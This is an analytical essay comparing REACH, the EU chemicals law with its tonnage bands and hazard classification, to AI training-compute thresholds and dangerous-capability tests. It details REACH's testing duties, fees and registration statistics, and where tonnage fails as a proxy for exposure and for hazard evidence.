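# Tonnage bands and hazard classification in EU chemical law as a precedent for AI compute thresholds and capability tests

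## Background: hazard, exposure and the two kinds of trigger

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals and dates from 2006. It works through triggers, which are conditions that place a legal duty on a company once met. One kind depends on quantity. The more of a substance a company makes or imports each year, the more it must find out about the substance's effects on people and the environment. The other kind depends on how dangerous the substance is. If a substance causes cancer, for instance, controls can apply however little of it anyone makes.

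Rules for advanced AI now use a similar-looking pair of triggers. The amount of computation used to train a model helps decide whether its developer faces closer scrutiny, and tests of what the model can do affect which safeguards it needs. Chemical regulators have worked with tonnage and hazard classification for much longer, and have had time to find out where each one fails.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

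Chemical regulation distinguishes hazard from risk, which ordinary speech treats as near synonyms. Hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm, whatever its use. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people or the environment. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on both hazard and exposure.

Bleach shows the difference between hazard and risk. The UK government's *Sodium hypochlorite general information* describes household bleach, at a concentration of 6% or less, as a mild to moderate irritant. Accidentally swallowing a small mouthful usually causes little more than a burning sensation and thirst. Any amount of concentrated bleach, or a large amount of household bleach, may cause life-threatening corrosive damage. The active chemical and its intrinsic capacity for harm are the same in every case, but the dose differs. Bleach in a sealed bottle on a high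 shelf is just as hazardous, but it poses almost no risk because exposure is unlikely.

A risk assessment therefore has two parts, which the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that led to REACH, describes separately. Hazard assessment identifies a substance's harmful properties and its potency. Exposure assessment identifies where the substance comes from and calculates the dose an organism takes up, or the amount that escapes into the environment. In the last step, as the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* describes it, assessors compare toxicity data with measured or estimated exposure to see whether the exposure is high enough to cause concern.

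Exposure is often harder to assess than hazard. A laboratory can study a hazard once and everyone can use the result, but exposure depends on what each factory and household does with the substance. When national authorities assessed older chemicals in the 1990s, they often could not establish all the relevant uses.

This is one reason people disagree about whether hazard alone should be enough to restrict a substance. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, presents the case for acting on hazard. If a substance causes cancer and goes into widely used products, regulators can assume a risk by default and skip the expensive case-by-case assessment. Opponents think regulators should study exposure first, because careful handling may reduce the risk enough for use to continue.

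### Too many substances to study

Companies reported 100,106 substances on the European market in 1981. Twenty years later the Commission estimated that about 30,000 of these sold in volumes above one tonne a year. By then authorities had chosen some 140 for comprehensive risk assessment and had finished assessing only a small number of them.

Testing every substance in depth would cost too much. The Commission put the basic set of tests at about €85,000 per substance and the most extensive package at about €325,000. Buying the extensive package for all 30,000 substances would have cost nearly €10 billion. The Commission estimated that clearing the backlog would cost €2.1 billion over eleven years, or roughly €70,000 per substance, less than the price of the basic set. An average that low is possible only if many substances get very little testing, and the Commission planned to require little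 for the roughly 20,000 sold at between 1 and 10 tonnes. Many of the standard tests use animals, so animal welfare was another reason to limit testing.

Leaving untested substances alone could also be unsafe. About 70% of the newer substances that companies had tested systematically met the legal definition of dangerous, which includes irritants as well as carcinogens. That share may not hold for older chemicals, but it gives no reason to presume they are harmless.

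The old rules were also circular. Authorities could demand further tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which they could hardly ever do without test results. A rule for choosing which substances to study has to work before anyone knows how hazardous they are. A rule based on quantity does, because a company knows how much of a substance it makes before it has tested anything.

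### From the 1967 directive to "no data, no market"

European law on dangerous substances began with a directive of June 1967 that aligned national rules on classifying, packaging and labelling them. A second directive, in 1976, allowed restrictions on selling and using certain substances. In the recitals of REACH, the opening paragraphs that set out the reasons for the law, EU lawmakers cite the shortcomings of these two directives and two other laws as grounds for the new regulation. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2007) contains the full recitals.

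The decisive flaw dates from 1981, when a duty to test and notify new chemicals took effect but exempted everything already on sale. Substances declared to be on the market in September of that year were classed as "existing", and later ones as "new". A company had to test a new substance before selling more than 10 kilograms, and do more testing at 100 kilograms and again at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tiers based on quantity are therefore older than REACH. The exempt existing substances made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market.

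By 2001 the system had produced good knowledge of about 2,700 new substances but left large gaps for the rest. The European Chemicals Bureau, then the Commission's technical office for chemicals, found significant gaps in the public data even on substances produced at more than 1,000 tonnes a year. The split also put safer products at a disadvantage, because a firm that developed a replacement for an old chemical had to pay for tests that the old chemical's makers had never done. The Commission concluded that the notification system had hindered innovation. It also cited asbestos, benzene and the pesticide DDT, which governments had controlled only after the damage was done, because nobody had known of the harm before use became widespread.

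Environment ministers discussed the problem in Chester in April 1998, and in February 2001 the Commission's White Paper proposed a single system for new and existing substances, with registration starting at one tonne a year. This was looser than the 10-kilogram rule for new substances but far stricter than the rule for existing ones. The proposal would also move the work of generating and assessing data from public authorities to companies. According to the European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001), members backed the single system that November by 242 votes to 196, with 35 abstentions, and wanted to go further than the Commission.

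REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), became law on 18 December 2006. Its Article 5 is headed "No data, no market", which fairly summarises how registration works. Unless an exemption applies, a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must send a dossier on the substance's properties to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs much of REACH. Existing substances had staggered registration deadlines, the last of which was 31 May 2018. According to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), a company that misses the deadline may not make the substance in the EU or place it on the market there until it has registered.

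The article *No data, no market… really?* argues that regulators and industry settle into systematic compromise because the companies hold more of the information and resources. On this account, co-operation makes REACH workable but somewhat erodes the principle in Article 5.

### Why the law counts tonnes

According to the recitals, information duties should rise with the volume that a company makes or imports because volume gives "an indication of the potential for exposure of man and the environment". It would be expensive to measure how much of each of 30,000 substances reaches people's lungs or rivers, but every company can count what leaves its plant. A substance made by the thousand tonnes generally has more chances to reach somebody than one made in small quantities.

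A second reason is what companies can afford. Another recital limits the duty to assess hazards and risks to companies above a certain volume, "to enable them to carry the associated burden". The Commission had observed in 2001 that sales of a low-volume substance do not bring in enough to pay for extensive testing. A tonnage band, the range of tonnes per year that determines what a company must find out, is therefore a proxy for both likely exposure and ability to pay. The two often go together but need not, and a limit set with affordability in mind may leave out substances that matter.

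Tonnage does not indicate hazard, so a tonne of a potent carcinogen falls into the same band as a tonne of a harmless substance. The law distinguishes them through its other trigger, hazard classification, in which companies or authorities assign a substance to legally defined hazard classes based on test data and other evidence. Classification then triggers duties under many laws, including rules on package labels, workplaces, water and waste. The two triggers are also linked, because much of the evidence for classification comes from tests that become compulsory at certain tonnages.

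### The counterparts in AI

Training an AI model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week; leading models often need tens of thousands of chips. Developers plan such runs carefully because they are so expensive, and can estimate the total compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts. Like a tonnage figure, this estimate is available before anyone has tested the product.

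A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the typical rationale, which is that governments use compute as a proxy for capabilities and risks so that scrutiny can begin before a model causes trouble in use. Heim and Koessler, who regard compute as a very crude proxy for risk, call the threshold an "initial filter", a phrase that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adopts. They think the threshold should determine which models deserve a closer look but, apart from a few precautions, not which safeguards a developer must adopt.

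The closer look includes dangerous-capability tests, which examine whether a model can do serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. These tests need a trained model and considerable effort. A model may perform much better after further training or with better tools, so Heim and Koessler want testers to use such enhancements to bring out its full abilities before judging it. A developer or regulator can then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which stated safeguards become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, but that capability thresholds can help to determine whether such a decision may go ahead and what extra safety measures it requires.

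EU chemical law pairs an easily measured proxy with a direct test of danger, and the practical question is what regulators can learn from it when building a similar regime for AI. The resemblance may be looser than it looks, because tonnage stands in for exposure, whereas regulators use compute mainly as a sign of what a model can do, which is closer to hazard. Lessons about where a proxy fails might still apply, and lessons about how to combine it with a test of danger might apply better still, but each has to be checked separately.

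### Earlier comparisons

Very little published work makes this comparison. Several proposals for licensing AI are modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but chemical registration has attracted only scattered attention. The most direct treatment is a blog post by Leigh Dodds, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), described there as a thought experiment based on a "cursory look" at EU and US law. Dodds suggested that companies using AI for well-defined purposes, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, should register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and document their safety. Dodds was most interested in REACH's requirement that companies registering the same substance share test results, which reduces animal testing and spreads the cost, and wondered whether AI developers could similarly pool training and test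 data. The proposal does not discuss tonnage bands or training compute.

Four years later, in *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) cited REACH as one of several precedents for a national register of AI models, alongside US registers of drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. They noted its one-tonne entry point and its special treatment of substances of high concern, but did not base their own entry rules on either. Their rules still look rather like a chemical law. A model would have to be registered if its compute, training data or size exceeded a set limit. The compute limit would be a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biological weapons, or shown to make work in those fields easier. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access, which is close to REACH's rule of "no data,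 no market". McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to rely on capability tests, but chose proxies because they judged the tests of 2024 inadequate.

Two later works use chemical law for a narrower purpose, to consider how to treat AI systems that a company uses internally before any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses US rules that let a company make a new chemical for research or test marketing without the usual notice to the Environmental Protection Agency, but still require it to assess the health risks or even show that the activity poses no unreasonable risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) applies REACH's distinction between scientific research and research aimed at a product to AI development. It identifies scale as one of the two main parameters behind that distinction, since scientific research normally uses less than one tonne a year. Of the four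 works, this one comes closest to treating tonnage as a guide for AI, but its discussion of tonnage concerns the boundary of a research exemption.

Even Heim and Koessler, who looked for precedents for an initial filter, do not cite REACH, although its tonnage bands also use an easily measured quantity to decide where closer study is needed. Their examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking a contaminant's concentration before ordering a fuller ecological assessment, and the EU's extra duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The parallels between tonnage and compute, and between hazard classification and capability tests, are therefore mostly inferences from the two bodies of law and evidence, with little prior scholarship to confirm or contradict them.

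## How annual tonnage sets the information a company must provide

A rule that ties duties to a quantity must specify whose quantity counts, over what period, and which amounts to leave out. Any compute threshold for AI must do the same. REACH does this in its registration rules, and the details matter because a difference of a few tonnes can decide whether anyone has to test a substance for harm to reproduction.

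### Counting the tonnes

Under ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021), each legal entity that makes a substance in the EU or imports it counts only its own tonnes. The entity estimates how much it will make or import in the calendar year, and must register before it reaches one tonne. If production starts late in the year, the entity may use its forecast for the next full year, so that it does not have to update its registration within months.

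Tonnage is counted per legal entity, so a company with several plants adds their output together, while subsidiaries that are separate legal entities count separately. An importer of mixtures multiplies the tonnage of each mixture by the substance's share of it and adds up the results. If the importer knows only a range for that share, it uses the highest figure, so 100 tonnes of paint containing 5 to 12% of a pigment count as 12 tonnes of pigment. Finished goods count only if the maker intends them to release the substance, as with a scented toy, but then all of the substance in them counts, not just the part that escapes.

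Amounts below one tonne are exempt, and water, nitrogen and other substances that lawmakers consider well understood and of minimal risk are exempt in any quantity. Amounts that go into food, animal feed or medicines are also exempt because those products have their own laws. For the same reason, the active ingredients of approved pesticides count as already registered for that use.

Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration because there are so many of them and such large molecules generally cause little concern. Their makers and importers must still register a monomer, one of the small building blocks, if it makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and at least one tonne a year, and no supplier has already registered it.

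An intermediate is a substance that a company uses up in making another one. REACH does not apply to intermediates that companies never isolate from the process. Companies must register other intermediates from one tonne a year, but they can submit much less information if the substance is made and used under strictly controlled conditions. In ECHA's *Registration Statistics* for October 2017, 4,595 of the 11,839 substances were registered only as intermediates.

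Companies developing a product or process can also use more than a tonne of a substance without registering it if they notify ECHA and pay a fee. The exemption lasts five years, and ECHA can extend it by up to five more, or by ten for medicines and for substances that stay off the market. ECHA can also require that only the staff of named customers handle the substance and that the company collects any that is left over. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 275 of these notifications for the year.

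A company subtracts exempt amounts from its annual total before determining its tonnage band. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 11 tonnes, uses 2 for product development and registers the other 9, which puts it in the lowest band. In another, a company makes 2,300 tonnes, of which 1,700 are used as a strictly controlled intermediate. The remaining 600 determine how much information it must provide, so the requirements that begin at 1,000 tonnes do not apply. The adjusted total is therefore probably a somewhat better guide to exposure than total output, because it excludes much of the substance that stays inside closed equipment.

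### What each band adds

Article 10 of REACH lists what a company must include in a registration dossier: the identity of the company and the substance, the substance's uses, its classification and labelling, advice on safe use, and summaries of studies of its properties. Under Article 12, the required studies depend on which of four annual tonnage bands the substance falls into. Annexes VII to X list the tests that each band adds.

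The table lists the main tests for five concerns, based on the September 2015 consolidated text of REACH. Later amendments have changed some of the conditions.

| Tonnes a year | REACH annexes that apply | Gene damage | Repeated exposure | Reproduction | Cancer | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Mutation test in bacteria | No test | No test | No test | Screening test for ready biodegradability |
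| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | Chromosome damage test in mammalian cells, then a gene mutation test if results so far are negative | 28-day animal study | Screening study in animals | No test | Test of breakdown by water |
| 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX | Animal study if a cell test is positive | 90-day animal study | Prenatal study in one species; extended one-generation study if earlier results suggest harm | No test | Simulated breakdown in water, soil and sediment, unless the substance degrades readily |
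| 1,000 or more | VII to X | Possible second animal study after a positive cell test | Study of 12 months or more in some cases | Prenatal study in a second species; extended one-generation study | Animal study in some cases | Further tests if the safety assessment shows a need |

The requirements accumulate, so a company at 1,000 tonnes must satisfy all four annexes. They are also a minimum, because a company in any band must submit the relevant information it already has. For example, a firm making two tonnes must submit an old study showing birth defects if it holds one, although it need not commission such a study.

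In the lowest band, companies test for skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, poisoning from a single dose, and harm to water fleas and algae. They also test whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria, which gives an early hint that it might cause cancer, and whether microbes break it down. If they break it down quickly, the substance is unlikely to persist in the environment. A poor result leaves the question open until someone runs a simulation test, which only becomes a standard requirement at 100 tonnes. Some older substances that seem to pose little hazard need only physical and chemical data in the lowest band.

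Studies of repeated exposure begin at 10 tonnes, when laboratories dose animals for 28 days and look for organ damage. The reproductive screening study is small and can detect strong effects on fertility or newborns. In the prenatal study required at 100 tonnes, laboratories dose pregnant animals and examine the fetuses for malformations. The extended one-generation study follows the offspring into adulthood.

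Tonnage alone never triggers a requirement for a cancer study. Even at 1,000 tonnes, ECHA can require one only if use is widespread or people face frequent or long-term exposure. There must also be a warning sign, such as suspected damage to the genes of sperm or egg cells, or abnormal tissue growth in an earlier animal study. For most substances, companies' evidence about cancer is therefore indirect and comes from tests for gene damage and shorter animal studies.

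### The chemical safety report

From 10 tonnes a year, Article 14 requires a company to produce a chemical safety report as well as collect test results. The report documents the company's assessment of the substance's hazards and, where necessary, of the exposure and risk from each use.

The company first assesses the substance's hazards to human health, its physical hazards, such as explosion and fire, and its hazards to the environment. It also checks whether the substance is persistent (lasts in the environment), bioaccumulative (builds up in living things) and toxic (PBT), or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). If the substance is neither PBT nor vPvB and belongs to none of the hazard classes named in Article 14, the assessment can stop there. Otherwise, the company must estimate exposure for every use it has identified, throughout the substance's life cycle.

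The company then divides the estimated exposure by a derived no-effect level, the exposure below which it expects no harm to people. Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the company divides by 100 to allow for differences between rats and humans and among humans. The no-effect level is then 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If a worker takes in an estimated 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day, the ratio is 0.4, and the company can regard the risk as under control. At 0.8 milligrams the ratio is 1.6, and the company must obtain better data, refine its exposure estimate or recommend stricter precautions until the ratio falls below 1. The company makes a similar calculation for water, soil and other parts of the environment.

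From 10 tonnes a year, REACH requires the company itself to combine hazard with exposure. Below that, the dossier includes some basic information on exposure, but nobody has to work out whether hazard and exposure together amount to an unacceptable risk.

### Asking permission to test

Companies can run the tests in Annexes VII and VIII without prior approval. If they lack data for Annex IX or X, they must send ECHA a testing proposal and wait for its decision. *Annex X*, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, also requires a timetable for the highest band. Many Annex IX and X studies use large numbers of animals, and REACH allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. ECHA issued 70 draft decisions on testing proposals in 2025, according to its annual report.

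A company registering at 100 or 1,000 tonnes can submit a proposal to run a test instead of the test result, and sell the substance while it waits for ECHA's decision and then for the laboratory's results. The "no data, no market" rule is therefore strict for the basic tests but looser for the most informative ones.

### Ways round a new test

A company is supposed to run a new study only as a last step. It first asks ECHA whether anyone has registered the same substance. If so, it must request any existing studies on vertebrate animals it needs from the earlier registrants and try to agree on a fair share of the cost. ECHA's short guide notes that the company can use studies for free 12 years after they were submitted.

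A company may also use data from a similar substance, a method called read-across. If the body quickly converts two solvents into the same acid, a company registering one might cite tests on the other. Other options are computer models that predict toxicity from molecular structure, tests on cells instead of animals, and a weight-of-evidence case, which combines several sources that are each inconclusive alone.

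A company can omit a test if it is technically impossible, or if the company can show that no people or wildlife come into contact with the substance. The annexes also contain more specific waivers. An inorganic substance needs no biodegradability test. If a substance is already known to cause cancer by damaging genes and suitable controls are in place, the company can skip the reproductive studies, presumably because further evidence of harm would change little.

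The company must justify every departure from the standard list. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete before issuing a registration number, and in 2025 its staff examined parts of 31% of dossiers by hand. At this stage they verify only that a justification is present. Later checks test whether it is scientifically sound, but they cover only some dossiers, so incomplete data can get through.

### One substance from 0.9 to 1,200 tonnes

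An invented example shows how the duties build up. A company in the EU develops a cleaning solvent called melorane. Nobody else makes it, no exemption applies, and its sales rise steadily.

- At 0.9 tonnes a year the company does not register and REACH requires no tests. It may know little about melorane beyond how well it cleans.
- At 6 tonnes it needs a registration. It learns how easily melorane catches fire and dissolves in water, whether it irritates or causes allergies, how poisonous a single dose is, whether it causes mutations in bacteria, and how it affects water fleas and algae. It also finds that microbes do not readily break melorane down.
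- At 40 tonnes it learns whether melorane damages chromosomes, what 28 days of dosing does to rats, whether there are early signs of harm to fertility or offspring, and whether it poisons fish. It writes a chemical safety report and sets a no-effect level.
- At 400 tonnes it proposes a 90-day study, a prenatal study and long-term tests on fish and water fleas. Because melorane failed the biodegradability test, the company must also find out how long it lasts in rivers, soil and sediment, and whether it builds up in fish.
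- At 1,200 tonnes it proposes a prenatal study in a second species, an extended one-generation study, and long-term tests on creatures that live in soil and sediment. It considers a cancer study only if earlier results gave cause for concern.

*Article 12 Information to be submitted depending on tonnage* (2006) requires the company to tell ECHA immediately what further information it needs each time it enters a new band. Sales therefore determine when the company must provide more information. If melorane causes malformations but demand levels off at 9 tonnes a year, the company might sell it for decades without having to study its effects on reproduction.

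### Fees and numbers by band

The fee companies pay ECHA also rises with tonnage. The amounts below are in euros and come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025), which raised the standard rates by 19.5% to catch up with inflation but did not change the rates for smaller firms.

| Tonnes a year | Company registering alone | Company in a joint submission | Micro-enterprise registering alone | Moving up from the band below, alone |
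|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2,078 | 1,558 | 87 | n/a |
| 10 to 100 | 5,585 | 4,190 | 234 | 3,507 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 14,939 | 11,204 | 625 | 9,353 |
| 1,000 or more | 40,270 | 30,202 | 1,685 | 25,332 |

A company that moves up one band at a time pays the same in total as one that starts in the top band, so the maker of melorane would pay about €40,270 altogether. The fee rises much more slowly than the tonnage. It is €2,078 a tonne at the bottom of the lowest band and about €40 a tonne at 1,000 tonnes.

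New studies can easily cost a company more than the registration fee. In 2001, the Commission estimated that the most extensive package of tests would cost about eight times today's highest fee, though this estimate is rough and predates some of the tests now required. Companies can cut their costs substantially by sharing data, which may be one reason more than 90% of registrations in ECHA's 2017 statistics were part of joint submissions.

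Those statistics also sort substances by the combined tonnage of all companies. Excluding those registered only as intermediates, 1,968 substances came to less than 10 tonnes a year, 1,187 to between 10 and 100, 1,699 to between 100 and 1,000, and 2,390 to more than 1,000. The group above 1,000 tonnes was the largest partly because the final deadline for registering small quantities was still seven months away.

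By the end of August 2018, ECHA had completed 32,515 registrations for that deadline, covering 10,708 substances at 1 to 100 tonnes, of which 7,462 were new to the register. The register has grown slowly since then. In 2025 companies registered 362 substances for the first time, and 40 appeared above 100 tonnes for the first time. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary of an ECHA report, gives a similar average of 361 new substances a year for 2021 to 2025.

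### Eight importers of nine tonnes

The law assigns each company a band based on its own tonnage, but people and rivers are exposed to the combined tonnage of all companies. If eight unrelated firms each import 9 tonnes of the same substance a year, they import 72 tonnes in total, but each is in the lowest band. None has to provide a 28-day study or a reproductive screening study, or write a chemical safety report. A single firm importing 72 tonnes would have to do all three.

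In a joint submission at the standard rate, the eight firms would pay €1,558 each, or €12,464 altogether, while the single importer would pay €5,585. ECHA would collect more than twice as much in fees from the eight firms but receive less information. If eighty firms imported 0.9 tonnes each, the total would still be 72 tonnes, but none of them would have to register.

The problem disappears if any one company handles enough of the substance. A ninth importer with 1,200 tonnes would have to meet the requirements of all four annexes, and its findings about the substance's hazards would apply to everyone else's tonnes too. The eight importers' tonnes can also count together if they all buy from the same foreign manufacturer and it appoints one representative in the EU to register on their behalf. The gap is widest for substances that many small firms buy from many suppliers.

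ECHA can see the total. In April 2012, it announced that it would add up the tonnages in all full registrations of a substance and publish the result as a band (ECHA, 2012). For the eight importers' substance, the band would be 10 to 100 tonnes, but this would not add to anyone's duties. The published totals also do not show how many substances have a combined tonnage in a higher band than any single company's, because a total of 72 tonnes could come from one company or from eight.

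Counting tonnage per company is practical because a firm knows its own sales but often not those of its competitors, which can pay ECHA €1,949 to request that their tonnage bands be kept confidential. The rule also limits what a small firm has to spend. Lawmakers could have based the testing duties on the registrants' combined tonnage and let them split the bill, as they already do for shared studies, but a firm importing 9 tonnes would then face new duties whenever its rivals' sales pushed the total into a higher band.

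## What tonnage bands miss

The eight importers show that one company's tonnage can understate how much of a substance is on the market. But even an accurate market total may be a poor guide to how much of the substance reaches people, which is what lawmakers wanted tonnage to indicate.

### How well volume predicts exposure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has studied this in a project called ExpoCast, which predicts exposure to thousands of chemicals that nobody has measured in people. Its researchers used urine samples from a national health survey of a cross-section of Americans to estimate how much of each of 106 chemicals an average person takes in each day. They then looked for a few easily obtained facts that would predict which chemicals people take in more of.

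*Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project* (Wambaugh, 2014) lists the five best predictors of exposure to a chemical. One is total annual US production volume. The other four concern how the chemical is used: in both consumer products and industrial processes, in industrial processes alone, as the active ingredient in pesticides, or as another pesticide ingredient. Together the five explain about half of the variation in average exposure between chemicals. According to the study's abstract, which appears in *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014), this held for every demographic group, and the researchers used the same five predictors to estimate exposure to 7,968 chemicals.

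All five predictors together explain only half of the variation, so production volume alone explains at most half, and probably much less. Most of the chemicals found in measurable amounts were not high-volume ones. In an earlier round of the project, Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues found that information on use predicted exposure best (*High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project*, 2013).

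Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019) later raised the explained share to about 80%, for 114 chemicals, in *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*. They grouped chemicals by how they reach people (through consumer products, food, pesticide use or industrial emissions) and combined 13 exposure models with other data, including production volume. Contact through consumer products was associated with an intake 145 times the overall average. Production volume on its own was also associated with higher intake from consumer products, but in the combined model it made a clear difference only for pesticides. Volume therefore provides some information about exposure, but adds little once a researcher knows how people come into contact with a chemical. Hubbard, Ring and colleagues (2022) accordingly based the screening tool in *Exposure Prioritization (Ex Priori)* on how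 chemicals are used. The tool covers 1,108 chemicals in 228 types of consumer product.

Categories based on use can also mislead. The 2014 model estimated the average intake of triclosan, an antibacterial, at 0.0012 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Other assessments had estimated 2.5 to 2.9 micrograms, at least 2,000 times higher. Wambaugh attributes the error to the grouping of triclosan with active pesticide ingredients, most of which reach people in much smaller amounts than other chemicals do.

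These results do not apply directly to REACH. Of the 106 chemicals, 76 were active pesticide ingredients, which other EU laws mostly cover, and only 14 were industrial chemicals with no consumer use. The EPA also used national totals, whereas a REACH band reflects a single company's tonnage and so is probably an even weaker guide.

Evidence from European water supports the use of tonnage somewhat better. Arp and Hale (2022), in *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources*, collected studies that had looked for chemicals in rivers, groundwater, wastewater and drinking water. The studies had found 509 substances on the REACH register, of which 229 had registered volumes above 10 tonnes a year. The other 280 show that low-tonnage substances reach water too, although some may have come from uses outside REACH, such as medicines. But there are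 far more substances below 10 tonnes than above, so the studies had found only about 3% of the chemical structures in the lower group, compared with about 6% in the higher one. This comparison, which Arp and Hale do not make, suggests that higher tonnage roughly doubles the likelihood of contamination, but it is rough because monitoring studies look only for selected chemicals.

A substance's tonnage can understate or overstate how much people are exposed to it. In *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023) call tonnage a "clearly imperfect surrogate" for human exposure. They expect some low-tonnage substances to reach people over long periods without adequate data, and some high-tonnage substances to be tested extensively even though they reach hardly anyone.

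### No test, no classification

Tonnage is a poor guide to exposure, and hazard classification does not catch everything that tonnage misses. Classification depends on evidence, and REACH requires much of that evidence only at higher tonnages.

Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, worked out the tonnage at which the required tests become good enough for each type of classification. They used the classification criteria then in force, which the EU has since replaced.

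| Hazard | Tonnes a year at which REACH can supply the data | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from a single dose | 1 | Some older substances are exempt from the test |
| Gene damage | 1 | A positive cell test must lead to an animal study |
| Harm from repeated exposure | 10 | The company has not obtained a waiver for the 28-day study |
| Harm to reproduction | 100 | The company proposes the studies and ECHA approves them |
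| PBT or vPvB properties | 100 | The company proposes the studies and ECHA approves them |
| Cancer | 1,000 | ECHA requires a cancer study, which it need not do |

The table omits the reproductive screening study required from 10 tonnes because its results are usually too weak to support a classification. Some low-tonnage substances are still classified for cancer or reproductive harm, since a company may have better evidence from an old study or from other people's published research. Where no such evidence exists, nobody is required to find out whether the substance causes these harms.

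Rudén and Hansson point out that the law treats an untested substance in the same way as one that has passed its tests. If melorane, the invented solvent, stayed at 9 tonnes and nobody studied its effects on reproduction, it would carry the same label as a solvent that a laboratory had tested and found harmless. Rudén and Hansson proposed a warning symbol for substances that lack basic toxicity data. The symbol would not require new tests, but it would give companies a reason to run them.

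One of Rudén and Hansson's fears, that older substances would escape the basic tests in the lowest band, has largely not come true. In 2009 nobody knew how many would escape, and they thought companies might end up testing all of them or none. By the end of 2019, companies had registered 9,520 substances at 1 to 10 tonnes, and only 256 of these had physical and chemical data alone. The basic tests are therefore nearly universal, and the gap is in the hazards they cannot detect.

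Botham and colleagues measured that gap by dividing possible harm to health into eight concerns, from skin damage to cancer, and checking which ones each band's required tests address. In the lowest band, which contains 39% of substances, the tests fully address only skin and eye damage and skin allergy. The study of single-dose poisoning mainly records whether animals die, so it is unlikely to detect most non-lethal effects. For 81% of substances, the required tests do not fully address long-term exposure, cancer or harm to reproduction. Only the tests for the top band, which contains 19% of substances, cover all eight concerns. These percentages imply a total of about 12,400 substances, although the abstract refers to more than 20,000. They also reflect only what the law requires, and a company may have submitted more or less.

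The available data on persistence show the same pattern. Arp and Hale searched for evidence on how quickly 13,405 chemical structures break down, covering substances on the REACH register and their known breakdown products. The evidence was insufficient or contradictory for 41% of all structures, but for only 20% of those above 10 tonnes. They attribute the difference to the PBT and vPvB assessment that becomes compulsory at 10 tonnes.

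They judged 3.1% of all structures to be persistent or very persistent, and 6.5% of those above 10 tonnes. But the share they judged not persistent also doubled, from 19% to 40%. Among structures with a firm verdict either way, 14% were judged persistent in both cases. This suggests that low-tonnage substances seem less persistent mainly because fewer of them have been studied, though the 14% figure is not in the paper and the structures with firm verdicts are not a random sample.

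### The count of CMR substances

The same question arises for substances that are carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR substances). Categories 1A and 1B cover the known and presumed cases. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) counts these substances in ECHA's database at the end of 2019. The table covers the 9,264 substances that companies had registered at 1 to 10 tonnes with the full basic data, and separates those that some company had also registered at a higher tonnage. The percentages are calculated from those counts. A substance can belong to more than one class.

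| | Only at 1 to 10 tonnes | Also above 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| All substances | 5,744 | 3,520 |
| CMR, category 1A or 1B | 85 (1.5%) | 209 (5.9%) |
| Carcinogenic | 38 (0.7%) | 125 (3.6%) |
| Mutagenic | 8 (0.1%) | 37 (1.1%) |
| Toxic for reproduction | 51 (0.9%) | 116 (3.3%) |

Substances with a higher-tonnage registration were four times as likely to be on record as CMR. If the true rate were 5.9% in both groups, the low-tonnage group would contain about 340 CMR substances, of which about 250 would be on sale but not identified as CMR. These figures illustrate scale and are not an estimate. The true rate could be above 5.9%, since even high-tonnage substances rarely undergo a cancer study.

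Missing tests could produce such a gap even if the groups did not really differ. Placing a substance in category 1B for cancer or reproductive harm usually takes animal studies that REACH never requires below 100 tonnes. When a larger company has registered the same substance, its studies reveal the hazard to everyone.

There could also be a real difference between the tonnage groups. A CMR classification brings stricter rules on workplaces, consumer products and waste, so a company that sells 3 tonnes a year may decide to stop selling the product, while one that sells 3,000 tonnes has more reason to continue. The higher group also contains basic industrial chemicals that many companies need, including one CMR substance with 188 registrants, and these may differ chemically from specialised products made in small amounts.

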